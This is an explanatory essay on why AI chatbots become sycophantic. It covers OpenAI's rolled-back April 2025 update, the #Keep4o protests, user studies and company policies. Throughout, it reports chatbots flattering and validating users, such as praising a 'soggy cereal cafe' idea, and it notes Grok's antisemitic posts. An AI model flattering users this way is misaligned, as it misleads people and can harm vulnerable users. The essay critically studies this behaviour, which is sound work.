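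The doubts came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge its manner. According to OpenAI, some of them thought it felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later described as wrong.

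Complaints began immediately. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The case strongly supports the premise about companies, since OpenAI used approval to train the update, test it and decide to release it. It also supports the premise about users better than most of the experiments do, because users in the A/B test returned more often rather than just predicting that they would. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people didn't want extra sycophancy. However, the update changed more than the model's agreeableness, so better memory or fresher information could have brought people back. OpenAI also hasn't published how much more often users returned.

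The case is less clear about the strength of pressures against sycophancy. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, which suggests that they are strong, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored version, were annoying in this way. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before. It remained the default until August.

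### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating, and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in the new model. Users protested, and Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By August 12 it was available by default to all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's pledge to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

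*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Users said it was more creative or had become part of their business, and some grieved for it as a friend. One objected to GPT-5's manner by writing that "a lot of smart people are assholes". Many were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away their choice.

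A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found a similar mixture when it sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. Of these posts, 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

GPT-5 also had faults unrelated to personality. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports complaints about short answers, slow responses and tighter limits on the number of prompts. The backlash is therefore evidence that people get attached to a particular assistant, but not that they get attached to flattery.

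### What a vocal minority proves

The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People who didn't notice the change, or liked it, had no reason to post, so we can learn almost nothing from the protest about what the average user wanted.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice after promising "plenty of notice." It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates demand for the model in several ways.

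Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Those customers also had to select it from a menu, and most people stick with the default. OpenAI had already changed the newer models in response to the protest, so some of GPT-4o's admirers may have found what they wanted in GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

Even 0.1% of users could be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that it could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily audience in the hundreds of millions. At 300 million, 0.1% would be 300,000 people who still made the effort to use a model from 2024.

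Even so, the large majority of users moved on. The protest was unrepresentative, but it mattered because OpenAI listened to it. Companies can have good reasons to listen to a few committed customers, who may pay more, use the product more and influence others. In April 2025 the most vocal users had hated a sycophantic update that the average tester liked, and in August they demanded the return of the more validating model. OpenAI gave way within days both times. Vocal users can therefore push a company to make its assistant more or less validating, depending on which users complain.

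### Does personality make customers switch?

There seem to be no sound public data on how many people change assistants because of personality. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported the model's return, but its headline doesn't give the number of cancellations. To measure the effect of personality, we would also need to know how many customers would have cancelled anyway, and how many left because of the slower responses or tighter limits.

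Some users change their habits because of sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found forum users who had told ChatGPT not to be sycophantic, thought the instructions made it less intelligent, and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Sales figures would not show this change unless the user also cancelled a subscription.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the closest thing to a controlled test, letting people choose after each conversation whether to keep the same chatbot or get a different one. In those short tasks, having a newer model affected people's choices more than having a more agreeable one. But the chatbots had no names, prices or memory of the user, and people lost nothing by switching, so the result may not hold for someone who has been telling ChatGPT about their divorce for six months.

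OpenAI could answer the question by randomly assigning customers assistants with different personalities and recording who cancels over the next year. It may already have such data, since it runs similar tests before every update.

### Are assistants becoming more agreeable?

If the incentive argument is right, sycophancy should rise over time until something stops it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with the opening messages they sent to 54 models from eight companies. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could be due to chance. Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version the researchers deliberately made more sycophantic.

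That fits the idea that companies have already found the level users like and have no reason to go further. But the test used only the first reply to messages about economic decisions, with no history of past conversations, which assistants increasingly have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversation history also raised it, even when the history belonged to a different person. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

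Companies have strong commercial reasons to personalise. In December 2025 Newsday carried a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. Personalisation could make an assistant more sycophantic towards individual customers without changing the underlying model's test results.

Another part of the argument is that assistants are more agreeable than is good for users, and testing this requires some measure of what is good for them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to the ordinary chatbot with people who decided alone. Although the chatbot mostly gave arguments for the user's side, it brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made answers to questions with a correct solution slightly more accurate. Of 249 experts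 asked to predict the effect, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Their explanation is that the chatbot flattered people but also told them things they hadn't considered. Someone leaning towards a risky investment has probably thought of the possible gains, so one sentence about fees may influence them more than three about returns.

This is good news about using an ordinary assistant instead of none, but it doesn't refute the incentive argument, because an assistant can be better than nothing and still be too agreeable. The moderating effect almost disappeared with the extra-sycophantic version, so a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one might have helped people more. The tasks were also mostly impersonal, and the researchers say that sycophancy may do more damage where someone's identity or self-esteem is involved.

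Companies that measure success by how often people return may also count users who are doing badly as their greatest successes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but a measure of daily use would be misleading in either case.

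### What pushes the other way

People who doubt the incentive argument can point to three pressures against sycophancy: a company's reputation, professional customers, and failures that everyone can see.

The April 2025 rollback shows that reputation matters. Noshin and colleagues found that many forum users already believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them hooked, and a company that wants people to trust its advice would not want them to believe this. Lawsuits also cost money. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

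Business customers should care more about correct answers than about compliments. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, students were far worse at repairing programs with a chatbot that validated their mistakes than with one that corrected them, yet they rated the two equally helpful. Businesses often measure results, so they could detect and penalise sycophancy that individual users don't notice. This argument is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that business customers have changed what companies build.

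All three pressures work best against obvious sycophancy. People may share a screenshot of a chatbot praising a soggy cereal cafe, but they are unlikely to share a calm answer that leaves out the best argument against quitting a job. Users also found an assistant that agreed with them in a neutral tone more sincere than one that added compliments. Bad publicity could therefore lead companies to remove the flattery but leave the one-sided content, which changed people's opinions most in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

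In October 2025, two months after OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI still judged the model's personality partly by how many people came back, though it doesn't prove that the company made the model more sycophantic to meet the goal.

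### What companies have changed

After the failed update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and treat problems of personality and honesty as grounds for stopping a launch even when user tests look good. The last promise is the most important because it directly addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also the hardest to keep, since managers would have to overrule favourable test results based on expert judgement.

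The company also promised a choice of default personalities. By November 2025 users could pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and by January 2026 they could adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. These settings let people choose a friendly assistant without imposing one on everyone. They are harmless if they change only the tone, as with the warm assistant that still advised Dana to wait. But making a model warmer can reduce its accuracy, and the users most likely to pick the most validating setting may be the people for whom validation is worst.

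On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It now has five values, including honesty and care, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. OpenAI wants its models to serve what users value, and treats users' instructions as usually the best guide to that. But if Dana tells ChatGPT to support her decision, she may also value not running out of money in two months, and the model has to judge which matters more to her. The older version already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, so a written policy isn't enough to prevent it.

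When Anthropic described Claude's intended character in June 2024, it rejected having the model adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, calling this pandering and insincere. In November 2025 it published a test of political even-handedness that gives Claude matching requests from opposite sides and compares the quality of the replies. Anthropic also wants Claude to be reticent about its own views on divisive political questions, much as a professional would be with the public. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, Claude usually declined to take a position on abortion.

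xAI has done more to make a distinctive outlook part of its product. Elon Musk presents Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to assistants he considers too politically correct. In July 2025 the company's instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. That month Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI removed the instruction. A reputation for bluntness doesn't rule out agreeing with users, either. In Timoneda's test, Grok 4.3 matched the opinions of conservatives on abortion.

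Outsiders can test what an assistant says, as Timoneda did, but they can't easily tell why its answers changed. Raphaël Raux, an MIT researcher whom LaMontagne interviewed, says developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help. It would be useful for companies to publish, from tests they already run, how much more often users returned to each new version and how much more often that version agreed with them when they were wrong.
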